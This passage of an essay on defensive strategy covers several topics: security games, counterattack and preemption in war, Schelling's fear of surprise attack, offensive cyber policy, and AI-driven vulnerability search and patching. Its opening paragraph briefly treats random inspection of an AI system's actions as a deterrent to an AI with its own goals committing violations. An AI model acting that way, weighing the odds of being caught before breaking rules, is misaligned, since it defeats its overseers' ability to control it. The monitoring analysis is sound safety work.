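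This describes deception more realistically, but it loses much of what makes security games useful. A guard who follows the two-thirds schedule can prove that no attacker with those values will gain more than 3.33 on average. A language model playing the attacker can only produce examples of what an attacker might write, and a person or a different model may write something else.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using security games for AI safety, where inspectors also have too little time to check everything. If they check 5% of actions at random, this deters a violation only if the penalty for getting caught is more than 19 times the gain from the violation. A company that cuts corners can be fined that much. For an AI system with goals of its own, the penalty would have to be something it wants to avoid, such as being shut down, and the inspectors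 would have to know how much it wants to avoid it.

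## Defenders who strike first: counterattack, preemption and active defense

Guards on a random schedule still wait for the attacker to pick the day and the target. A defender can take away some of that choice by attacking too.

Clausewitz thought a good defense had to end in a counterattack. In Book VI of *On War*, he calls the sudden change to the attack "the flashing sword of vengeance" and the most brilliant moment of the defense. He argues that a defender who has won an advantage must use it, because otherwise the enemy will recover and attack again.

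Knowing when to strike is difficult. Clausewitz lists several choices, from attacking the enemy as soon as it crosses the border to retreating into the interior while the march wears it down. The longer the defender waits, the weaker the enemy is likely to be, but the more territory the defender gives up. Frederick the Great struck early at Hohenfriedberg in 1745, attacking an Austrian army as it came down from the Silesian mountains. In 1810, Wellington waited behind the fortified lines of Torres Vedras in Portugal until hunger and bad weather forced the French to retreat.

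### Kursk, 1943

An attacker is usually most exposed when its advance has just stalled, near what Clausewitz called the culminating point. By then the attacker has sent in its reserves, its flanks are long, and its troops hold ground they haven't had time to fortify.

In the summer of 1943, the Soviet line bulged westward around Kursk, and Germany planned to cut off the bulge with attacks from the north and south. Soviet intelligence learned of the plan months in advance. In April, Marshal Georgy Zhukov advised Stalin to let the Germans lose their tanks against prepared defenses before counterattacking with fresh reserves. The defenders then dug belt after belt of trenches and laid close to a million mines.

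The Germans attacked at Kursk on 5 July 1943. They gained about 15 kilometers in the north and 35 in the south. On 12 July, Soviet armies struck the German line near Orel, behind the force attacking from the north, and that force had to turn back to protect itself. Hitler, who was also worried about the Allied landing in Sicily, called off the offensive the next day. In the south, the main Soviet counterattack began only on 3 August, after Soviet attacks elsewhere had drawn away several German armored divisions. The Red Army retook Kharkov on 23 August, and Germany never regained the initiative in the east.

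A counterattack that came too early went much worse. On 12 July, a Soviet tank army charged the southern German force near Prokhorovka while the Germans were still strong. The Soviets permanently lost more than 200 tanks, and the German units facing them lost only a handful.

The Soviets had about 1.9 million soldiers in the area, including reserves, against some 780,000 Germans, so Kursk doesn't show that defending first and then counterattacking would work between equal armies. The Russian military historian Grigori Krivosheev, in figures published in the 1990s, put Soviet casualties at about 860,000, roughly four-fifths of them in the two counteroffensives. Clausewitz would have expected heavier losses in attack than in defense, but only the counteroffensives regained territory.

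### Preemption and prevention

The Soviets also tried to strike first at Kursk. Prisoners revealed when the German attack would start, and Soviet guns fired on the assembly areas shortly beforehand. Zhukov later wrote that the guns had fired too early, while the Germans were still under cover. A Soviet dawn raid on German airfields failed because German radar detected it.

A side launches a preemptive strike because it believes an attack is imminent. A counterattack doesn't depend on such a prediction, since the enemy has already attacked. A preventive strike depends on a prediction further into the future, because it targets a threat that is still forming, such as a rival's weapons program.

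Suppose a country would lose 100 in a surprise attack, 20 if it preempted that attack, and 40 if it started an unnecessary war. Preemption reduces its losses by 80 if the enemy was about to attack and adds 40 if it wasn't, so striking first is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack is above one third. In the earlier example of Israel's mobilization, a 1% chance was enough because a false alarm did so little harm. Evidence that justifies calling up the reserves may therefore be far too weak to justify a strike.

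Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967 is the best-known case of preemption. In May, Egypt had moved a large army into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had called up its reservists, which brought much of its economy to a halt. Israeli aircraft then flew in low, after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed, and destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft in a day, most of them on the ground. Israel won the war in six days and lost fewer than 1,000 soldiers.

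Historians still argue about whether Egypt was about to attack Israel in 1967. Its army had prepared an offensive for late May, which President Nasser canceled after American and Soviet warnings. American intelligence saw no sign of an imminent attack and expected Israel to win whoever fired first. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet just before the war, said in 1982 that Egypt's troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser was going to attack, and added: "We decided to attack him." But Israel's leaders could not be sure of Nasser's intentions at the time, and they might have lost their air force if they had waited until they were. In October 1973, Golda Meir decided against striking first because she feared losing American support.

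Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive, because the reactor was not yet operating. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons program.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Both air forces were vulnerable on their runways in 1967, so each side had reason to fear that the other would strike first. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such fear could start a war that neither side wanted. In the version reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because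 he thinks the other is about to.

The table uses Schelling's numbers. Each entry is the payoff to the side choosing the row, and the other side faces the same payoffs.

| | Other side waits | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best result for both sides. A side that is sure the other will wait does best to wait too. But suppose it thinks there is a chance p that the other will attack:

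Expected payoff from waiting = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 0.5 = 1 − 1.5p

Expected payoff from attacking = (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.5p

Attacking becomes the better choice when p, the chance that the other side attacks, is above 0.5. More generally, if a successful first strike is worth h and its victim loses h, the threshold is 1 − h. When h is 0.9, a 10% chance of being attacked is enough to make a peaceful side strike first.

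Schelling wanted to know whether the two sides' fears would reinforce each other. In his simple model, worrying about the other side's worries either adds nothing to the risk of attack or leads directly to war. If both sides know that each has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, both still choose to wait, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If one side's chance is above 50%, the other attacks in self-defense, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well.

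Fears can build up gradually when each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A side that feels threatened will launch on weaker evidence, so it is more likely to launch by mistake, and the other side feels more threatened in turn. As a rough illustration, suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 2% plus half of the other's chance. Both chances then settle at 4%, since 2% + 4%/2 = 4%. If each side reacts more strongly, adding nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20%. When a first strike is worth 0.9, the two sides stay at peace in the first case and fight in the second.

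One of Schelling's remedies is for a side to visibly weaken its own ability to surprise the enemy. If a strike worth 0.9 achieves surprise only half the time, its expected value is 0.45, and the threshold rises from 10% to 55%. He even thought a side might benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system, as one business partner might buy the other a padlock so that neither could empty their shared vault alone. Schelling (2005) called more broadly for "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely.

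Preemptive wars are rare. Dan Reiter found in 1995 that three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the war of 1967. Leaders may hold back because they expect to be blamed for firing first. But Schelling worried mainly about nuclear forces, which might leave leaders only minutes to decide, and earlier wars provide little evidence about such decisions.

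### American cyber operations

Some governments have made striking first in computer networks a standing policy. In 2018, the US Department of Defense announced that it would "defend forward," meaning it would disrupt hostile hackers at their source, even when their activity fell short of armed conflict. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organization, called its approach "persistent engagement." Its planners reasoned that threats of retaliation had not stopped rivals from stealing data and spreading propaganda every day, so the United States should oppose them every day too.

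According to press reports, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organization, around the US elections of November 2018. It also sends teams to search for intruders in the networks of allies who invite them. It publishes some of the malicious software the teams find, which forces the intruders to replace their tools.

The policy has since broadened. TechRadar's *Japan joins list of countries turning towards offensive cyber operations* describes the 2026 National Cyber Strategy, in which the Trump administration promises to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive cyber operations and says the United States will not limit its responses to computer networks. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these operations work, because most are secret.

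### Japan's law

Japan, whose constitution restricts the use of force, adopted active cyber defense through two acts that parliament passed in May 2025. They let the police and the Self-Defense Forces, the country's military, break into servers used for attacks and disable them. This power took effect on 1 October 2026. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026), the authorities may act once they detect signs of an impending serious attack, so the law covers preemption as well as response. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026) quotes a senior official who compared the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases.

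According to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *Nhật Bản sẵn sàng vô hiệu hóa nguồn phát động tấn công*, Japanese officers can enter a computer through a security flaw, delete malicious software, change passwords or shut the machine down. They normally notify its administrator afterward. The police take the lead, and the military joins them against organized and carefully planned attacks. If the computer is abroad, officers must first consult the foreign minister. Such consultations will probably be common, since Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that 99.4% of the attack traffic that Japanese agencies observed came from foreign addresses.

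The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* reports that an independent commission headed by a former high court chief gives the final permission. In an emergency, the authorities can act first and notify the commission later, according to Mynavi News's *企業への不正アクセスが急増* (2026).

On 24 October 2026, GMO Internet, which rents out servers that customers use for automated currency trading, asked the government to use the new power against intruders who had taken customer data and were demanding money. Mynavi News's *能動的サイバー防御とは* (2026) explains that such a request doesn't oblige the government to act. The police can intervene only if serious harm is likely and the need is urgent, and GMO is not one of the infrastructure operators that the law mainly protects. Two days later, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi did not rule out using the power, according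 to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Says Active Cyber Defense Will Be Used Strategically*. The government would not say whether it had acted for GMO because, it said, an answer would help the attackers.

Japan can already disable hostile servers, but it has not yet started the monitoring meant to find them. According to Recorded Future, the provisions on collecting communications data take effect only in November 2027, about 13 months after the reporting rules. The data provisions are the most disputed part of the law because the constitution protects the secrecy of communications. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about hackers, expects attackers to shift toward foreign subsidiaries and smaller suppliers that the reporting rules don't cover, without attacking less overall. This would be the same kind of substitution that followed the introduction of metal detectors.

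### How long takedowns last

Police and technology companies have been disabling criminal networks for much longer, so more is known about the results. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software. Emotet was back by November. In February 2024, an international operation seized the servers of LockBit, a group that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment. LockBit opened a new website within a week, but Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency, estimated that ransom payments to the group fell by about 79% in the second half of the year. The police had also published LockBit's internal information, which probably made other criminals reluctant to work with it.

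The most careful study, by Anh Vu and colleagues, examined websites that sell attacks designed to overwhelm a target with traffic. Some of these sites were seized in two waves, the first in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, but drew 80–90% fewer visitors. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40% for at most about six weeks, and the second had little effect. A 30% reduction for six weeks prevents about 3.5% of a year's attacks.

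Takedowns therefore resemble the password resets in the FlipIt game, and defenders must be able to repeat them without much effort. A takedown can also disrupt an attack at a critical moment, even if the network later recovers. But criminals who stay free can rebuild, and many live in countries that won't arrest them.

### Decoys

A defender can also act against intruders without leaving its own network. In 1986, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, found an intruder searching for military secrets. He wrote many fake files about missile defense, and the intruder stayed connected long enough for telephone technicians to trace him to Hannover in West Germany.

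Companies now plant decoys, such as fake passwords, files and servers, that no employee needs to use, which greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose employees touch a decoy by accident once a month, half of all intruders touch one, and there is one intrusion a year. Then about one alarm in 25 is real, compared with one in 36,501 in the earlier example of monitoring software. If a tenth of the machines an intruder can see are decoys, an intruder who examines ten at random has a 65% chance of touching at least one.

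Decoys also slow attackers down. Kimberly Ferguson-Walter and colleagues (2021) had more than 130 professional security testers attack a simulated network. Decoys affected the testers' behavior most when they had also been told that deception was in use, so a defender may gain by announcing that it uses decoys while hiding which machines they are. But the testers weren't risking arrest or working for months, as real attackers may be, and an insider may know which machines are fake.

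### What striking back can cost

Defenders who strike outside their own networks need early and accurate intelligence. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so the machine that sends an attack may belong to another victim. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malicious software from hundreds of American routers whose owners were not suspects. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had been using the routers to hide its activity. A court had authorized the operation, and the FBI first tested its method on the same types of router. But restarting a router undid the protection against reinfection, and by November the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding its network.

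Less careful operations can do a lot of harm. In 2014, Microsoft obtained a court order to take over internet addresses from the company No-IP because criminals were using some of them. It accidentally disconnected many legitimate users and returned the addresses within days. Mistakes like this are easier to reverse than a bombing, which is the best argument for accepting weaker evidence in cyber operations than in war. That argument fails if the operation disables a machine that a hospital depends on, because the harm to patients may be irreversible.

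Escalation is another danger. Lohn examines several propositions about cyber conflict, including that it may invite miscalculation and that it has so far escalated only within cyberspace. In June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes against Iran after it shot down an American drone, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. No wider war followed. The cyber operation may have substituted for bombing, but that doesn't show that one would be equally safe in a crisis where both sides already expect war.

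The American scholar Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that a state often can't tell whether an intruder in its networks is gathering information for defense or preparing an attack. Defending forward can therefore create the fear that Schelling described. Hidden access may also stop working once the other side finds it, which gives each side a reason to use it early. Supporters of defending forward reply that rivals were already inside American networks before 2018, so holding back would not remove their reasons to attack.

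### Who may strike back

States have the most options because, as Lohn notes, only they can claim to use offensive cyber operations legitimately. Private defenders can set decoys, block traffic, share what they learn and ask a court for permission to seize criminals' servers, but in the United States the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally forbids them from breaking into an attacker's computer. Bills to relax this rule failed in 2017 and 2019. Japan's new law doesn't let companies strike back either, according to Mynavi News.

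AI could help defenders both on their own networks and on attackers' servers. On its own network, a company can let software disconnect a suspicious computer or cancel a stolen password within seconds, and a mistake mostly harms the company itself. ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reports that Japan is forming a government team that will use AI to counter hackers, and plans to strengthen its ability to access their servers. But Japan's approval process largely rules out software that strikes foreign servers on its own, because people must judge whether a strike is needed and, except in emergencies, get permission first.

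Two of the best-known sets of rules on AI don't set how much human control an automated cyber strike requires. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The ordinary laws on hacking and the use of force still apply to these strikes, so the exemptions don't make them legal.

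Requiring human approval for a counterattack takes time, which matters if an AI-assisted attacker can finish in minutes. Without that requirement, an attacker could route its traffic through a hospital and provoke the defender's software into disabling the hospital's computers. Two states with automated systems could also trigger each other's counterattacks, as in Schelling's model of imperfect warnings, before anyone could check whether the first alarm was real.

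## Whether AI search can find every opening before an attacker does

A defender who could close every opening in its own systems would rarely need to attack anyone else's. An attacker benefits from choosing where to strike only while at least one opening is unknown to the defender, or known but unprotected. If AI lets defenders search their whole attack surface first, attackers lose that advantage.

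Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded in April 2026 that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," after Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities in the browser (quoted in Willison, 2026). He calls the defects "finite" in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Holley is right only if defenders fix flaws faster than programmers add them. They also have to find nearly every flaw that attackers' searches would find, and repair it before attackers get to it. They have to be able to list the whole attack surface too, because a company can't search a server it has forgotten it owns.

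### How complete the search has to be

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker finds each one with probability 0.2, or about 20 in all. Defenders have already repaired each flaw with probability 0.95, independently of what the attacker finds. The chance that the attacker has found a particular flaw and the defenders have missed it is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so:

Chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 63%

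The defenders have removed 95% of the flaws, but the attacker probably still has a way in. The table shows how the attacker's chance of having a way in changes with the defenders' thoroughness and the overlap between the two searches.

| Share of flaws repaired | Attacker's chance of finding each flaw the defenders missed | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 87% |
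| 95% | 20% | 63% |
| 95% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.5% | 20% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 20% | 2% |
| Any | 0% | 0% |

Defenders can succeed without finding every flaw in a program, as long as attackers search in the same way and find only flaws that defenders have already repaired. An attacker with an unusual method is therefore more dangerous than one who works harder with the usual tools.

### Why more searching can help the attacker first

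Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides search more. In their model a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. The two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. If the defender finds a flaw, it repairs it, so the attacker benefits only from flaws that the defender has missed. When the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, neither more than N:

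Expected number of zero-days for the attacker = A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and each side puts in 10 units of effort searching for them, the attacker ends up with 9 zero-days. It has 25 at 50 units each, 9 at 90 units and none at 100. At low levels of effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. At high levels, the defender has found almost all of them, so the attacker's extra effort mostly turns up flaws it can no longer exploit.

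Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, because only so many troops fit along a front. An attacker can mass troops against gaps in a thin line, but a defender with enough soldiers can fill the front. They suggest that if France and Germany had each had twice the resources in 1940, France could have extended the Maginot Line and defended itself better.

However, their formula counts zero-days, and a defender with a weakest-link objective cares whether the attacker has any. For that defender, the improvement comes much later. If both sides independently find each of the 100 flaws with probability 0.99, the attacker has about one zero-day on average and a 63% chance of having at least one.

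The last flaws are also usually harder to find than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern still holds when effort has diminishing returns, but the change in the defender's favor can take a long time. If each month of searching finds half of the remaining flaws, defenders need a little over four months to find 95% of the original flaws and ten months to find 99.9%.

They call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. Better tools have the same effect as more effort on both sides, which helps attackers when effort is low. But attackers and defenders may find the same flaws more often with automated tools than with human searchers, which helps defenders.

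### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that different people rarely find the same flaw. He studied records of published vulnerabilities and found no clear sign that repairs were reducing the number of flaws left. If very many remain, an attacker would probably never have found the one a defender repairs. In that case, searching for flaws does little good, and publishing them can do harm because many users are slow to install the repair.

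In 2017, two groups of researchers tried to measure how often different people independently find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year, and that an exploit lasts almost seven years on average. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers and other widely used software, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

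The difference probably comes partly from the samples. People who build exploits to keep them have a reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice, while software makers receive many reports from people who use similar tools on the same code. At either rate, an attacker with ten zero-days would still have had eight or nine of them a year later.

AI seems to have increased the overlap, but unevenly. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten cheaper models on 95 published vulnerabilities that an AI system from their company, AISLE, had already found in eight open-source projects. Each model searched the vulnerable code four times. A model got credit only if it identified the same flaw, with the same cause and consequences.

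The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, and all ten together found 84 under the same conditions. A defender who had repaired everything the best model found would have left 19 flaws that attackers could have found with the other nine. Repeating a search with the same model also turned up new flaws. On average, one pass found only 68% of what four passes found. One pass by each of four leading models found about 68 flaws, slightly more than four passes by the best model.

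These results probably overstate the overlap between the flaws a defender finds and those an attacker finds. AI had already found every flaw in the test, so the test excluded flaws that AI tends to miss. The models were also told which files to examine. AISLE sells this kind of search, so it has a reason to show that the method works, though the test also shows how much a single scan misses.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, found much less overlap. They chose six flaws in operating systems and video software that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos Preview, or that public evidence linked to it. Three other models were given the right files and three attempts each at every flaw. They succeeded in 6 of 54 attempts, five of them by GPT-5.5. The models often settled early on other suspicious code and missed the real flaw. The paper labels one model Claude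 Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to a model from May 2025, so the test provides little evidence about newer Claude models. Each search also lasted at most 15 minutes.

The type of software explains some of the gap between the two studies. All six of the Mythos-linked flaws were in C, an older programming language in which programmers manage memory themselves. In Simecek and colleagues' test, the typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript, which runs on most web pages, but only 31% of those in C. Much of the software that other software depends on, including operating systems, is written in C. Different models can still find the same flaws in C code. In 2026, two security firms using different AI models found the same flaws in the core of the PHP programming language, which is written in C, within days of each other.

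### Whether the stock runs out

If two searches find many of the same flaws, that is a sign that few remain. Ecologists use this idea to estimate how many animals live in an area, by marking those they catch and counting how many marked ones they catch the next time. If one search finds 50 flaws, another finds 40, and 20 are the same, the estimated total is 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100. The two searches together have found 70, so about 30 remain. But if both searches use similar AI models, they will find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, and defenders will underestimate the total.

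In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied seven and a half years of vulnerability reports for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its emphasis on security, and found that flaws in the original code were slowly running out. People were reporting them less often, but finding half of them had taken at least 2.6 years. New code had also added flaws, and 38% of the reported vulnerabilities had entered the system after the study period began.

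A more direct way to learn how much a search misses is to plant flaws and count how many it finds. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the competing systems together found 54 planted flaws, about four-fifths of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 zero-days that nobody had planted, according to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026). This was an impressive result, but the first calculation suggests that an attacker with different tools would still have had many flaws to exploit.

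Several AI systems have searched for flaws in FFmpeg, a program that many browsers and media players use to read video. It has about 1.5 million lines of code, which people had tested and audited for two decades. Google's Big Sleep system found 13 vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview then found more. The security company depthfirst wrote that finding flaws in FFmpeg was getting much harder after these efforts, but its own system reported 21 more in June 2026, some dating from 2003, for about $1,000 of computing. The company was advertising its product, and the searches used different methods and budgets, so the counts don't measure how many flaws remain. But they show no sign that the flaws were running out.

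The evidence is more encouraging from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, says in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes before someone scanned the code with Mythos Preview. The scan flagged five vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports that three were known issues described in curl's documentation, one was an ordinary bug, and only one was a vulnerability, of low severity.

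In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service reported another 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the developers accepted five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which somewhat lowers the number accepted. Even so, two searches with strong models found nothing serious. This could mean that curl has few serious flaws left, or that these tools can't detect the ones that remain. The developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during the year, so the flaws had not run out before 2026.

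### Better models and new code

Newer models find flaws that older ones missed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Mozilla repaired between 17 and 31 Firefox security bugs a month in 2025, according to a chart that Willison describes. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser. Mythos Preview then found 271 that Mozilla repaired in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. The AI-assisted searches also found bugs that had been in the code for 15 and 20 years.

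The better model doesn't explain the whole increase, because Mozilla was also improving the software that directs the models and tests their claims. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes a large gain from method alone. Researchers at Arizona State University found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, using older GPT models. With a better workflow they found about 600, and after training the models on known vulnerabilities about 1,000, compared with 479 for Mythos Preview. The team couldn't report the flaws as fast as it found them, so outsiders may not have checked many of them.

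A defender who has found everything that today's tools can find is safe only until better tools arrive. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, defenders have repaired 60, and a new model can find 30 of the remaining 40. An attacker who gets the model first can choose from those 30 flaws, but gains nothing from it if defenders have already used it to repair them. For this reason, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before any general release, although Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

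Mozilla's later repairs show that one large search is not enough to find every opening. In April it fixed 423 security bugs, of which 41 came from outside reports and 111 from other internal searches. About a third of the 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other AI models and a third from older techniques, such as feeding the program random input until it crashes. Mozilla says it has not yet found all the bugs.

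Programmers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add 10 a month, and a scan at the end of each month finds half of the flaws in the program, which are then fixed. The number left after each scan settles at 10, because programmers add 10 more the next month and half of the 20 are then fixed. If the scan finds 90%, the number settles at about 1. If AI lets programmers write twice as much code with the same number of flaws per line, both numbers double, to 20 and about 2.

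AI-written code may also have more flaws per line. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, warn that people with little programming experience are adding poor AI-written code to public software collections, and that attackers are planting malicious code there. They give no figures for how common this is. Hammond Pearce and colleagues found in 2021 that about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub's Copilot were vulnerable. But they chose tasks where mistakes were likely, did not compare Copilot with human programmers, and tested a system that is now far out of date.

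New code also gives defenders an advantage, because they can search it before anyone else can run it. Mozilla plans to have AI examine every change as programmers submit it. If its models are as good as an attacker's, most new flaws will never reach users. Open-source projects gain less from this, because their changes are often public before release. And if a better model appears a year later, attackers can use it to search code that passed every earlier check.

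Defenders can also make whole categories of flaws useless without finding each one. Security researchers had reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox, which confines the code of web pages, by tampering with templates that more privileged parts of the browser relied on. Mozilla locked the templates, and according to its records, AI models have repeatedly tried this route and failed. The benefit depends on how many flaws fall into the category. Some people want to rewrite curl in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, but Stenberg estimates that this would probably have avoided only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

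### Openings that a search can't close

Many attackers don't need an unknown flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI-assisted campaigns they reviewed exploited missing updates, default passwords and services that should not have been open to the internet. AI can list such weaknesses quickly, but attackers can use them until someone fixes them.

Outside software, closing an opening is often much harder than finding it. One software update can protect a million computers for little more than it costs to protect one, while a guard protects a single door and has to be there every day. An AI system could study a building's plans and camera footage to find every unwatched entrance, but the owner might not be able to afford to watch them all. Hamas breached Israel's barrier around Gaza in 114 places, even though Israel knew exactly where the barrier ran.

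Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that growing investment on both sides eventually favors defense under two conditions. Full coverage of a point must stop attacks there, and the defender must be able to reach full coverage everywhere. They doubt that missile defense meets the second condition, because interceptors would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its missile and the defender fires one at each, on average 5 of 10 missiles get through, or 50 of 100. More spending on both sides then helps only the attacker. They consider full coverage more plausible against swarms of drones, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

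They leave phishing and pathogens to later work, and both look harder than software. A company can list its employees but not every lie that might fool one of them, and training reduces mistakes without eliminating them. The company can do more by making those mistakes harmless. If logging in requires a physical security key that works only with the genuine website, a password typed into a forged page won't be enough for an attacker to get in.

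In biology, nobody can list every pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and nobody can update human bodies the way Mozilla updates browsers. A vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and some people will refuse it. Searching first can even make the defender's position worse. Programmers can usually repair the flaws they find, but a researcher who identifies a dangerous pathogen may have no countermeasure and may give an attacker the idea. This is a more serious version of Rescorla's worry about publishing flaws. Defenders can avoid this risk with measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as cleaner indoor air, protective masks and monitoring for unusual outbreaks. These measures slow the spread of a disease, but they don't rule out infection the way a successful repair rules out exploiting a software flaw.

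## The race between repair and exploitation

Finding a flaw first protects users only after someone has confirmed the flaw, reported it to the programmers responsible, and written, tested and released a patch, and the users have installed it. Mozilla could do almost all of this itself for the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview found. For other software, a volunteer may have to write the patch, and thousands of organizations then decide separately when to install it.

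A defender who finds a flaw first can still lose the race, because an attacker may find the same flaw before the patch is ready or learn about it from the patch itself. An attacker can compare the new version of the program with the old one to see which lines changed and work out why. The attacker can then attack every computer that lacks the update, without having to search the whole program for a flaw. Programmers can't keep the patch from attackers, because they have to release it for users to install it.

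### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start. The company gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, but did not release it to the public. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* (2026).

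Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and on 22 May it published the number of flaws that had reached each step.

| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the model found | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
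| High or critical flaws reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| High or critical flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had therefore patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. If the unchecked candidates proved to be serious flaws at the same rate as the checked ones, the search had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2% of them.

Anthropic gave three explanations. Many maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably released patches without announcing them, and many had too much to do. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Customers using the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched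 more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

By November, the first explanation accounted for much less of the backlog. The table compares totals for flaws of every severity, so its May figures differ from the 530 and 75 above. The May totals come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later ones come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
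|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still waiting for a patch tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

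The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, and curl's developers classed most of the reports they got from Anthropic's scanning service as ordinary bugs. However, the 629 patches count as repairs once maintainers release them, even if nobody has installed them.

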